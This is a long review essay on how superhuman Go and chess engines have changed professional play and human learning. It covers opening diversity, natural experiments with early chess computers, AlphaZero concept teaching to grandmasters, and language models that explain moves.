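If everyone plays the same pattern, *H* is 1. If a hundred patterns are equally common, *H* is 100 × 0.01² = 0.01. Dividing 1 by *H* gives the effective number of patterns, which is the number of equally common patterns that would produce the same concentration. Choi and colleagues found that *H* rose about tenfold, from 0.005 to 0.05. The effective number therefore fell from about 200 to about 20.

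The index squares each pattern's share of play, which gives the most popular patterns nearly all the weight. The new favourite, at 18.7% of play, alone adds 0.187², or 0.035, to the index. Even when the top four patterns were at their peak, 63% of games used other patterns.

This concentration happened in the same years as the rise in novelty. An example with ten imaginary players shows how both can happen together. In the first season, each plays a different old opening. On the first day of the second season, nine switch to a new opening that they all found with the same engine, and one keeps his old opening. In the third season, everyone plays as in the second.

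| Season | Players using an opening new that season | Concentration index | Effective number of openings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0 of 10 | 10 × 0.1² = 0.10 | 10 |
| Second | 9 of 10 | 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 | 1.2 |
| Third | 0 of 10 | 0.82 | 1.2 |

In the second season, novelty rises because nine players have copied the same thing. By the third, the novelty is gone, but play is still less diverse than it was before the copying. Real professionals did not converge nearly this far, but a rise in the Novelty Index cannot by itself show that they were thinking more independently.

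Choi and colleagues also found that players now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on later parts of the game, which they can't prepare at home. People tend to play quickly when they already know the moves. The new patterns also seem better than the old ones, since they leave the two sides with more equal chances, at least according to an engine.

Convergence on one pattern doesn't prove blind copying, because players who understand the pattern perfectly will also converge on it if it is the best. Copying also predates engines. Beheim describes an opening sequence in which White's eighth move became popular in the late 1980s and had a respectable record. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the 20th century, criticised the move, and it soon vanished from professional play.

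### Why did the best players change the most?

The strongest professionals converged further than the weakest. In 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Before engines, the two groups' play had been about equally varied. Shin Jinseo is an extreme case. Yangcheng Evening News reports that he studies with AI for more than ten hours a day, and that 37.5% of his moves match its suggestions, against an average of 28.5%.

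Choi and colleagues think top players follow the engine more closely because they understand it better. An engine doesn't explain its choices, so a player needs a lot of skill to see the point of a new pattern and know what to do next. The best players also have no stronger human to learn from. This is plausible, but the data record only which patterns people played, not how well they understood them. Top players may also study longer or face opponents who punish outdated patterns more reliably.

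The result does not necessarily conflict with the same team's earlier study, because the two studies measure different things. In the earlier study, Choi and colleagues found that weaker professionals improved the quality of their moves slightly more than the best ones did. If a top player's old pattern lost him 0.5 percentage points and he replaces it with a perfect one in nine games out of ten, he gains 0.45 points on average. A weaker player whose old pattern lost him 2 points gains 1.2 on average, even if he switches in only six games out of ten. The top player copies more but gains less because his old pattern was already closer to perfect.

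### Openings over four centuries

Beheim's study of games since 1600 makes the recent changes look much smaller. It covers only Black's first move and White's reply. Of the 16,902 possible pairs of moves, after allowing for the symmetry of the board, only 256 appear in the database, and eight of these account for 90% of games.

The diversity of these first moves peaked in the early 1980s, when there were about half as many players as now. It then fell to a low in 1996 and a lower one in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. When superhuman AI arrived, diversity rose moderately. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but within a few years the rate of change was back to its level before AlphaGo. No new family of openings appeared. In the 1930s, by contrast, young Japanese professionals tried a range of radically different first moves, most of which later died out.

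Beheim calculates the rate of change by comparing each period's openings with those of the period before. The return to the old, low rate therefore means that players have stopped switching, but they may still be playing different openings from the ones they used before AI. In the ten-player example, nothing changes between the second and third seasons, yet nine of the old openings are still gone.

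Beheim's moderate rise in diversity is also compatible with the tenfold concentration in corner patterns. His main measure covers only the first two moves, which usually decide which corner points the players occupy, and engines had a larger effect on the moves that follow. The early corner invasion that AlphaGo made famous cannot show up in this measure, because it requires an opposing stone already in the corner and so comes at move 3 at the earliest. When Beheim followed games to the seventh move, he found that openings in which both sides start on the 4-4 points of neighbouring corners had become much more varied in the internet era and then narrowed again after AI.

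AI may not be the only cause of that narrowing. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review of research on how AI affects creative work, warns that any account of convergence has to separate the effect of AI from the effect of the channels through which it reached people. Professionals were already sharing games online and belonged to a few large groups instead of many small ones, so any strong new idea would have spread quickly. The corner patterns are harder to explain this way, because their concentration had been low and stable since 2003, through years of online play, and jumped only when engines came out.

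The long record also weakens a common argument that players copy engines, which is that human moves increasingly match an engine's. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that this match grew over 300 years of human games, nearly all played before any such engine existed. Later engines that learned without human games still arrived at the main openings people already used. Some of the agreement therefore comes from people and machines finding the same good moves independently. The steep increase since 2017 is much more likely to reflect learning from engines.

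### Are professionals playing harder positions?

All this evidence is about the opening. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) studies how complicated the positions are in the rest of the game, rather than how good the moves are.

Their measure, *strategic tension*, describes how much different parts of the board depend on one another. They use KataGo to predict who will end up owning each point, and they divide the board into groups of stones and contested areas. They then add a stone at a random empty point and see how the predictions change. After several such trials, they link groups whose prospects tend to shift together, with stronger links between groups that are close to each other. Strategic tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of link strengths, a single number that summarises all the links. It is low when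 players can settle each fight separately and high when one move can affect several fights.

Cerioli and colleagues applied this to major professional tournaments from 1980 to 2026, with about 150 games for each four-year period. Professionals since 2016 have sustained more tension than those of 2000–2015, and slightly less than Leela Zero. Tension is highest in the middle of the game, when nobody can have memorised the position. They conclude that players have learned from AI to leave more of the board unsettled, where their predecessors would have simplified.

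The timing only partly supports this. Tension was roughly stable until 2007 and began to rise around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's victory. It peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its old level. According to the paper, Go programs such as Crazy Stone were making progress before 2008, but they were probably too weak to teach professionals much, since Choi and colleagues saw no improvement even after Crazy Stone's 2015 release. Something else probably started the rise, so simply comparing games before and after 2016 overstates AI's effect, though AI may well explain the later surge.

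High tension alone doesn't indicate skill. Beginners produce more of it than professionals, and more even than a program that plays at random, because they fight at close quarters and leave weak groups everywhere. Cerioli and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between consecutive moves and the number of stones players captured. On both measures, today's professionals are close to engines and far from beginners. Over the decades, professionals have moved toward the engines mainly by capturing more stones, which could reflect several changes in style.

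Memorised openings might also explain some of the tension. If the corner patterns that engines prefer leave more groups unsettled, a player who copied them would reach a complicated middle game even without understanding it. Professionals still find such positions difficult. In games that are still close, they make errors more and more often through the late middle game, while engines' errors seem to stay rare.

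The rise in tension could still change how to read the flat results for the second half of the game. If positions have become harder since engines arrived, losing the same amount per move as before would mean that players have improved. Comparing moves from before and after 2017 in positions with equal tension would check this, and would test understanding better than any test that relies on the opening.

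## What did chess players gain from training with computers?

Players who could buy a chess computer in the late 1970s and 1980s improved more than players who could not, though the average gain was small. Elite players' moves have also become more accurate since the mid-1990s, but without a sudden jump like the one in Go, and it is harder to credit the improvement to machines. Unlike the Go record, the chess record covers a long period when machines were weaker than the best humans, so it can help show whether a machine must be superhuman to be useful in training.

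### Chess computers on one side of the Iron Curtain

The first commercial chess computer, the Chess Challenger, went on sale in the West in 1977. Soviet players had to wait until about 1989, because no Soviet factory made a competitive machine and a Western trade embargo kept out most devices with microchips. Gaessler and Piezunka treated this twelve-year gap as a natural experiment. Their sample includes over 20,000 players from Western Europe and the Soviet Union and more than 500,000 tournament games played between 1970 and 2000.

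The researchers used a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares how much each group's ratings changed. Comparing the ratings themselves would mix the effect of the computers with every other difference between the regions. Suppose Western players average 2,200 rating points before 1977 and 2,230 afterwards, a gain of 30, while Soviet players go from 2,300 to 2,319, a gain of 19. If the two groups would have gained equally without computers, the extra 11 points are the computers' effect.

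Nobody can check that assumption directly, but if it holds, the groups should follow the same trend before 1977, when neither had computers, and again after 1989, when both did. Gaessler and Piezunka found no systematic difference before 1977, a Western advantage while only Western players had access, and a return to a common trend afterwards. The return matters most, because a general Western advantage would not be expected to fade just when Soviet players gained access. However, the end of the Cold War changed much else in Soviet chess, so the second half of the experiment is harder to interpret than the first.

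The estimated gain was 11 rating points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 17. If one of two equally rated players gains 11 points, that player can expect to score 51.6% against the other instead of 50%, counting a draw as half a win.

The true benefit was probably larger, because the study records whether players lived where they could buy a computer, not whether they used one. A 1987 market survey estimated that about 1.5 million of West Germany's 9 million chess players, most of them casual, owned one. If half of the tournament players trained with a computer and only they benefited, their average gain would have been about 22 points.

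When a whole group of players improves together, their ratings also rise only through games against outsiders. Gaessler and Piezunka therefore looked separately at games between Western and Soviet players. Access to computers raised the chance of winning these games by 6 percentage points, measured as the change for players with access minus the change for players without it. Since one side's extra wins are the other's extra losses, this is a gain of about 3 percentage points in expected score, or roughly 21 rating points.

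The evidence from the moves themselves is weaker. The researchers scored 21 million moves with the engine Stockfish and found a slight improvement, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They also compared players' improvement as White and as Black. Early chess computers always opened the same way as White, which made them better opponents as Black, so people who trained on them would mostly have practised playing White. Players did improve more as White, but the difference was not statistically significant.

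### Practice against a stronger opponent

The first chess computers played like amateurs at best, and throughout the 1980s none on sale could match the world's top players, so players did not gain superhuman knowledge from them. Gaessler and Piezunka argue that computers helped by replacing scarce human training partners, and they have some evidence. The benefit was about a quarter smaller for players in countries with one standard deviation more chess events per player. Players with access to a suitable computer also entered fewer tournaments, perhaps because they no longer needed them for practice. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who grew up in Russia without such machines, has listed sparring partners that "never get tired" among the advantages of today's players.

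But practice alone was not enough. The gain went mainly to players weaker than the best machine on sale at the time. As a check, the researchers reran the analysis as if the machines had been 250 or 500 rating points stronger, which put many players in the wrong group. The effect shrank considerably and often disappeared. A machine therefore had to be better than its owner to be useful, but it did not have to be superhuman. A stronger opponent also shows a player better moves, so the study cannot fully separate the value of practice from that of knowledge.

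Because weaker players benefited first, the computers seem to have narrowed the gap between players. Between 1980 and 1988, the spread of ratings (their standard deviation) grew by about 7 points in Western Europe, compared with about 15 in the Soviet Union.

Players with access to chess computers also benefited less from their opponents' blunders. Gaessler and Piezunka counted a move as a blunder if it was among the worst tenth of moves. An opponent's blunder raised the chance of winning by 32.4 percentage points for players without access to computers, and by 2.8 points less for players with access. The researchers attribute this to a lack of practice in training, since computers do not get tired or distracted as people do.

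This drawback was modest. Computer access still added 4.9 points in games with a blunder, 2.8 fewer than the 7.7 it added in games without one. Part of this difference may arise because a player who is already likely to win after a blunder has less room to improve. In INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, Gaessler and Piezunka recommend combining machine training with practice against people. Their paper also suggests building occasional human-like errors into the machines.

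### Elite players from 1985 to 2021

By the mid-2000s engines had overtaken even the world champion. Bilalić and colleagues asked whether elite players' decisions improved as this happened. For each year from 1985 to 2021, they took the world's 20 highest-rated players, the top 20 under 20 and the top 20 over 65. They used Stockfish 16 to score 11.6 million moves by these players and their opponents. They left out the first ten moves of each game, which players at this level usually know by heart, and everything after move 60.

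Their main measure, *accuracy*, is 100% if a player always chooses the engine's top-ranked move, and it falls as his moves reduce his chances of winning. Unlike a measure of lost advantage in pawns, it gives little weight to mistakes made when one side is already winning easily.

| Group | How accuracy changed | Sudden jump | Correlation with the best engine's rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 20 | Rose from the mid-1990s to the early 2010s, then levelled off | None | 0.75 |
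| Top 20 under 20 | Rose throughout most of the period | Around 1999 | 0.57 |
| Top 20 over 65 | Little lasting change until the mid-2010s, then rose | Mid-2010s | 0.52 |

The very best players improved only slightly. Between 1995 and 2010, the share of their moves that matched the engine's first choice rose by about 2%. An earlier study of world champions and their opponents found a rise of over 8%, but it covered far fewer players.

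The high correlations in the last column prove little. Engines became stronger almost every year, so anything else that rose steadily over that period would also correlate with engine strength. The groups' membership also changed from year to year. If more people take up chess seriously, the best 20 will be stronger even if nobody's training has improved. The Go studies avoided this problem by comparing players with their own past level.

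The juniors' jump around 1999 is more suggestive, because powerful home computers and engines were spreading then. But the internet and large game databases were spreading too, and young players could have learned from any of these. Bilalić and colleagues call their evidence on this period largely circumstantial. The seniors' later jump began before the new neural-network engines arrived, and it may partly reflect better data, since few of their games survive from the early years.

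The record age for becoming a grandmaster, the highest title in chess, fits the same timing. Bobby Fischer set the record in 1958 at 15 years and 6 months, and it stood until Judit Polgár beat it by 2 months in 1991. By 2002 it had fallen to 12 years and 7 months. In 2024 it was 12 years and 4 months, so nearly all of the fall came before neural-network engines. However, each record reflects one exceptional child, and it also depends on how many children compete and how many chances they get to earn the title.

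Bilalić and colleagues found no sign that neural-network engines improved elite play. Accuracy among the top players and juniors fell in 2020 and 2021, which they suggest may reflect the pandemic or shorter time limits. Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated player, went 125 classical games without a loss between July 2018 and October 2020. In June 2019, he called AlphaZero his "hero" and said its influence had made his style very different. His moves in 2018 and 2019 were among his best by an engine's measure, but no better than those in 2012 and 2013.

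The contrast with Go may be due to the engines players already had. Before AlphaGo, the best Go program was far weaker than professionals, so the new engines let professionals learn from superhuman play for the first time. Top chess players had already trained with superhuman engines for more than a decade, so another improvement added little. Chess engines had also surpassed humans gradually, which would explain why there was no jump at that point either. But the study cannot rule out an effect on the first ten moves, where preparation with an engine is most useful.

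### The engine upgrade of 2020

Neural-network engines may have done more for ordinary tournament players. Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, was the first version of the free engine to evaluate positions with a neural network. In *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026) studied 3.9 million classical games from 2015 to 2023 and found that the share of draws rose from about 24% before the pandemic to 28% after it. Ratings barely changed, as one would expect if all players had improved together.

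Draws are useful here because stronger players draw more often. Before the pandemic, two opponents rated 2,000 drew about 30% of their games, and two rated 2,300 drew 40%. A general rise in draws could therefore mean that players at every rating had become stronger. Ben-Moshe and Genesove worked out which old rating *f*(*R*) used to produce the results that players rated *R* now get:

*f*(*R*) = 559.9 + 0.792 × *R*

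A player rated 2,000 after the pandemic performed about as well as a player rated 2,144 before it, an apparent gain of 144 points. The apparent gain was 206 points at a rating of 1,700 and 82 at 2,300. If this trend continued beyond the range of the data, the gain would reach zero at about 2,690. That is close to the level of the elite players whose accuracy did not improve, so the two studies may not conflict.

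But the larger gains for weaker players depend heavily on this conversion. The draw rate rose by only 2.4 percentage points in games between players rated 1,700, compared with 5.8 points between players rated 2,100. Among weaker players, draw rates used to vary little with rating, so a small rise converts to a large rating gain.

When the same two people met again with the same colours, their draw rate also rose by about 4 percentage points after allowing for rating changes, so differences in who came back after the pandemic don't fully explain the increase. There was almost no upward trend before 2020, and the higher rate lasted until the data end in late 2023.

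The cause is much less certain. The data contain no moves and no record of who used an engine. Many people also spent the pandemic playing online, which could have improved their chess or changed their preparation without Stockfish 12. They might simply have become more cautious, or memorised more openings that lead to level positions. Scoring the moves from these games, especially those after the opening, would show whether the players had actually improved.

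### Preparing with an engine and playing without one

Professionals now do much of their opening preparation with engines. *When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025) describes players routinely using engines to test their ideas and prepare for particular opponents. It draws on 271 hours of commentary from world championship and qualifying tournaments, along with interviews and other material. The technology site TechSpot reports that masters often play the first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following lines they have checked with an engine. Some of the accuracy that Bilalić and colleagues measured from move 11 onward may therefore come from memory.

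Players also have to understand the positions well enough to play them without the engine. The German grandmaster and trainer Jan Gustafsson calls uncritical use of an engine "hitting spacebar", after the key that plays its top suggestion. A player who prepares this way looks strong until the opponent leaves the prepared line, and can then lose without knowing why. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) points out that an engine's scores often have limited practical value, because a position may be good only for someone who can find a long series of exact moves.

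Some players now exploit this gap between engines and people. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world title, the 18-year-old Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu chose an opening move that engines had long considered inferior. His opponent had to think for himself, and Praggnanandhaa won. The chess writer Peter Doggers says players used to seek a clear advantage from the opening, but "now they're going for surprises".

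It is unclear whether openings have become more or less varied overall. In a survey reported in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60% of respondents agreed that heavy reliance on AI had flattened differences in playing style, while all of them thought surprise was still crucial. A count of the openings people actually play, like Choi and colleagues' count of corner patterns in Go, would be better evidence than these opinions.

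None of these chess studies recorded how many hours players train with and without an engine, so any advice about the right balance is based on experience. Tournaments guarantee a lot of practice without an engine. For example, Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana played for more than 50 hours across the 12 classical games of their 2018 world championship match.

The ban on engines during play keeps that practice worthwhile. Anicker notes that by 2017 a human who intervened in an engine's play could only make it worse. If tournaments allowed engines, a strong player would have little to contribute and little reason to stay strong. Krakowski and colleagues provide some evidence for this. In tournaments that do allow engines, they found that AI made players' traditional abilities obsolete. Under the ban, an engine helps a player only through what he has learned or memorized before the game. The ban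 also exposes lost skill quickly, because a player who has come to depend on his engine will start losing games.

It is hard to say how much skill the rule preserves, because all conventional tournaments have it, leaving no comparison group. The rule also rewards memory, not just understanding. Carlsen has promoted freestyle chess, which randomises the starting position and makes memorised openings largely useless. Accuracy in such games would be a better test of what players have learned from engines.

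### Poker

Professional poker looks like a similar case, but the evidence is much weaker. Players study with *solvers*, programs that calculate strategies an opponent would find hard to exploit, but researchers have measured only how well machines play. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the program Libratus beat champion players at two-player poker in 2017, and how its successor Pluribus later beat professionals at six-player tables. It also reports that Libratus made aggressive "overbets", bets larger than the pot, which were not part of top-level play at the time. That description of how people played is based on expert testimony, not a count of hands. Any claim that professionals have since improved by studying with solvers is also testimony, unless someone compares their decisions before and after. This would be harder than in chess, because luck has a large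 effect on results and players often fold without showing their cards.

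## Can what a superhuman system knows be taught to experts deliberately?

Possibly, but the best evidence is a study of only four chess grandmasters, who each solved about two dozen puzzles. They did better after studying examples that researchers had extracted from AlphaZero. The study can't show that they learned the specific ideas behind those examples.

Players usually learn from an engine by entering a position and working out why it prefers one move to another. They tend to look for reasons they already know, so they can miss an idea that has no name. Some researchers have therefore searched for such ideas inside an engine's neural network and tried to teach them through examples. Others have made engines' output easier to interpret, or trained language models to explain moves in words.

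### Finding an idea inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero's neural network processes a chess position in layers. Each layer turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers, called activations, and one late layer produces 16,384 of them. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that researchers can predict many familiar chess concepts from these activations, even though AlphaZero was not trained on human games.

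Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing superfluous. They represent each concept as a direction among AlphaZero's activations, which is a list *v* of weights, one for each activation. The weighted sum of a position's activations *z*, written *v* · *z*, measures how strongly the concept is present in that position.

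AlphaZero's search supplies the raw material. From any position it explores many continuations and prefers one of them. If it prefers that line because of some concept, the concept should be more strongly present along that line than along a clearly worse one. The researchers therefore solved this problem for each concept:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*, *j*) for every *t* ≤ *T* and *j* ≤ *J*

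Here *z*⁺(*t*) is the list of activations *t* moves into the preferred line, and *z*⁻(*t*, *j*) is the list at the same depth in a worse line that branches off after *j* moves. *T* is the length of the lines, either 5 or 10 moves, and *J* is the latest branching point. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Keeping it small pushes most weights to zero, so only a few activations define the concept. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best.

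A *v* of all zeros satisfies every condition in the formula as written but is useless, so the actual calculation presumably requires the preferred line to score higher by some fixed margin. Suppose the margin is 1 and a layer has only three activations. In one comparison the preferred line's activations exceed the worse line's by (2, 0, −0.5), and in another by (1, −0.5, 0.5). The smallest *v* that works is (1, 0, 0), which gives differences of 2 and 1, so the concept is whatever the first activation measures.

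### Which concepts are worth teaching?

Most directions found this way are useless. With 16,384 weights to adjust and only a few dozen conditions, some direction will nearly always fit, but it may describe something every player knows or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues reduced the number of easy ideas by starting from positions where the final AlphaZero disagreed with a version 75 rating points weaker, and then applied two filters.

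The first filter was *teachability*, which they tested on a weaker network. For each concept they collected *prototypes*, positions where the same inequality holds between AlphaZero's preferred line and a worse one. The student was a version of AlphaZero saved earlier in training that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions. They trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

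The researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved less than those trained on a concept's prototypes, even when the test positions were random. Prototypes therefore seem to be good training material in general, and a student can improve by studying them without learning the particular concept they illustrate.

The second filter was *novelty*, measured against games between grandmasters. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from human games and as many from AlphaZero's own games through the network. From each set they extracted the main directions along which the activations vary, then tried to rebuild each concept from them:

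novelty = ‖*v* − Σ *β*ᵢ*h*ᵢ‖² − ‖*v* − Σ *γ*ᵢ*a*ᵢ‖²

The *h*ᵢ are directions from human games, the *a*ᵢ are directions from AlphaZero's games, and *β*ᵢ and *γ*ᵢ are the weights that give the closest fit. A positive score means AlphaZero's games describe the concept better. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions they used. This filter removed another 27.1%, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

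This is a weak test of whether an idea is new to people. The concepts came from AlphaZero's games, so directions from those games should have an advantage in describing them. An idea may also be rare in human games because opponents prevent it, even if grandmasters understand it.

### Four grandmasters

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names the participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked at home on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They spent two hours choosing moves and writing down their reasoning, then one hour studying AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same positions, and finally two hours on new positions for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which positions shared a concept.

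The researchers chose these positions more strictly than the ones for the student network. They checked AlphaZero's evaluation by having it play each position out against itself, and removed endgames with a known solution. They did not require AlphaZero's move to be much better than the alternatives, because that would have left mostly short tactical puzzles.

In a puzzle for one of the concepts the players had to find, White is ready to bring out a bishop. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first played it to g5, where Black can drive it away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and only then retreated to e3. This leads to the same position as the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6. The difference matters in a later line where White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, nine points of material for six by the usual count. With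 the pawn on h6, Black's king is exposed and White is better, but White is losing if the pawn is still on h7.

In another puzzle for the same concept, White plays a quiet queen move to prepare to push a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the shared idea as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and preventive goals, but say it isn't clear exactly what the positions have in common. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

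| Player | Solved before | Solved after | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 1 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) | 11 |

The 2025 paper lists player 4's second score as 7 of 15, but the reported improvement of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16. Its figure of 36 to 48 puzzles per player seems to count the first set twice. Each player saw 24 to 32 different positions.

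### Did they learn the concepts?

All four players improved, but the numbers are small. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which doesn't fit their other figures. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. An average of 0.85 means a total gain of 11 puzzles, and any whole-number changes that match those counts and that total have a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than seven. If each of the 10 scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least 8 would have risen about 5.5% of the time.

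The lack of a control group is a bigger problem than the sample size. After an hour with AlphaZero's solutions, a player knows that the answers tend to be quiet, unnatural-looking moves and can look for them. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, though they think players of this standard already look for such moves. Their experiment with networks did include a control. In the human study, half of the grandmasters could have studied equally hard AlphaZero positions unrelated to the concepts on the final test. If they had improved as much as the other half, the concepts would have added nothing.

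It is also unclear whether the players lacked a concept to begin with. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, argues that grandmasters often know the idea and see it in the position, but reject the move because they miss something several moves later. In the bishop example, provoking a pawn move is an old idea, and the grandmaster may have missed that the queen sacrifice works. That would be a failure of calculation, which a lesson in concepts would not fix. The players' notes give this some support, since in the final stage the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another.

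The scoring makes the results harder to interpret. Players got credit only for choosing AlphaZero's move, and got none if their written reasoning was wrong. In one drawn position, several other moves were just as good. In another, AlphaZero forced an immediate draw, and a grandmaster objected that this was the worst choice in practice, because other moves risked nothing and gave a human opponent the chance to go wrong. A professional player could reasonably reject AlphaZero's choice there.

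The test positions were new to the players, so nobody could pass by remembering solutions. But the method used the same direction *v* to select both the lessons and the test, so the scores measure whether players can recognise more examples of what the method picked out, not whether they play better chess. The exercise took about five hours and had no later test, so it is also unknown whether the improvement lasted.

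Teaching failed for at least one concept, which involved taking space on the board instead of winning back material. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this concept before the lesson, but missed it in another puzzle afterwards. The method might work even less well for weaker players. Schut and colleagues chose elite players because the concepts were meant to lie at the edge of human knowledge, and top professionals have also followed engines most closely in Go.

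No larger replication seems to have followed. The study shows reasonably well that researchers can find teachable material inside a superhuman system without knowing in advance what they are looking for, which is also why it interests alignment researchers. It is not yet good evidence that experts gain more from this material than from an hour studying any strong engine's games.

### Engines that are easier to learn from

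A simpler approach is to change what the engine displays. Go engines originally showed the chance of winning, which barely changes after a mistake once the game is one-sided. Such positions are common. In the data that Chen, Deng and Paullada used to train a model in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), 45.2% of the estimated chances of winning were below 1% or above 99%.

KataGo also estimates the *score lead*, the number of points by which a player is ahead. This estimate stays informative in one-sided games, so a student who is far behind can still see that a move was bad because it lost four points.

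KataGo also produces an ownership map, which Cerioli and colleagues describe as giving each crossing on the board a value between −1 and +1, according to which player will probably control it at the end. Suppose a move shifts ten crossings from 0 to 0.5 in Black's favour. Each crossing counts +1 if it ends up Black's and −1 if it ends up White's, so the move gains Black about five points, and the map shows which part of the board they came from. The player still has to work out why the move gains them. Nobody seems to have tested whether people learn more from points and maps than from percentages.

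An engine's best move can also be a bad recommendation for someone who can't play the follow-up. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade and colleagues, 2024) studied chess variants in which a strong engine cooperates with a much weaker partner. Standard engines did badly because they don't account for who will play the other moves. The researchers trained agents that did better in these games than an engine based on AlphaZero, despite being weaker at ordinary chess. The weaker partners were also engines, so the study tested cooperation rather than teaching. It does show that finding the best move is a different skill from finding a move that a weaker player can use.

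Later work has tried to model the weaker player directly. Maia-3, a chess model described in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), imitates human play, including its typical mistakes. KataGo has human-like versions for 27 ranks, from beginner to top amateur and professional. A tutor could use such a model to find the student's mistakes that players one or two ranks higher no longer make, since the student can probably learn to avoid those.

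### Explanations in words

Language models can now play Go and chess well and describe their reasons, but their moves are much better than their explanations. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called LoGos on about 10 million Go positions with KataGo's analysis, 100,000 pieces of commentary, and worked solutions in mathematics and programming. It chose one of KataGo's candidate moves in 88.6% of 1,000 test positions, slightly more often than a model that imitates top human players.

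Strong amateurs then judged 226 of LoGos's answers. The move was right in 218, but only 121 of those came with a correct explanation, while 60 explanations were ambiguous and 37 were wrong. Some of the ambiguous explanations were phrases such as "establishing strong positional influence", which fit almost any opening move. This is unsurprising, because the final stage of training rewarded LoGos for good moves, accurate win rates and the right format, but not for true explanations.

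Chen and colleagues tested whether a version of LoGos could apply *atari*, one of the most basic terms in Go. A move gives atari when it leaves an enemy group with a single empty neighbouring point, so that the next move can capture it. They built 1,000 pairs of positions that differ in the location of one stone, so that the same move gives atari in one position but not in the other. The model labelled both positions correctly in only 14.6% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. In most pairs it answered "atari" both times.

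The model was more likely to misjudge the move when it mislabeled it as atari. In the second position, the move is a serious mistake that leaves an average 4.6% chance of winning, against 48.6% for a good alternative. When the model clearly preferred one move, it preferred the mistake 90.8% of the time if it had called it atari and 50% of the time if it had not. Chen and colleagues had retrained a small version of LoGos for this test, so the original may do better. A beginner who trusted the model's vocabulary would still learn something false that a few lines of ordinary code could have checked.

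One solution is to connect the language model to a chess engine's network, as *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) does with a system called QUEEN. As QUEEN writes each word, its language model can draw on the activations of Leela, a strong chess network. QUEEN first learned to answer factual questions about the board, such as which pieces attack a square. It then went through seven rounds of training on its own analysis. In each round, it explained the positions after three candidate moves, another language model merged these explanations into one for the original position, and QUEEN learned to produce the merged version directly. Its rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697, close to the median grandmaster's 2,730 on the same scale.

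QUEEN was worse at explaining moves than at choosing them. In tactical puzzles, its first move was sound 91.6% of the time, but its whole predicted line was free of mistakes only 68.8% of the time. So in more than a fifth of puzzles, it recommended a reasonable move but supported it with faulty analysis. OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol, a far weaker player at 2,071, judged how well both systems used chess concepts. It gave QUEEN 2.76 out of 5 and itself 3.61. It may have favoured its own style, but Bhaskar and colleagues also acknowledge that QUEEN is weak in this area. They suspect that invented motifs survive when the system merges its explanations.

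A similar system in *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) uses the engine's activations to decide how much to write about each move. It writes a paragraph about a move where features such as king safety change abruptly and a single clause about a routine one. Even if the explanations aren't good, their length could help a student see which moves deserve study.

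### Does the explanation match the computation?

An explanation can be true of a position without being the reason the system chose its move. Human commentators often explain engine moves this way, and players learn from them. Such explanations are probably enough for teaching known ideas. But when the engine relies on something people don't understand, its actual reason matters. A model trained on human commentary will tend to supply a familiar reason, and experts may accept it because it is familiar. Schut and colleagues taught with examples instead of words partly because any description in ordinary language will resemble existing ideas.

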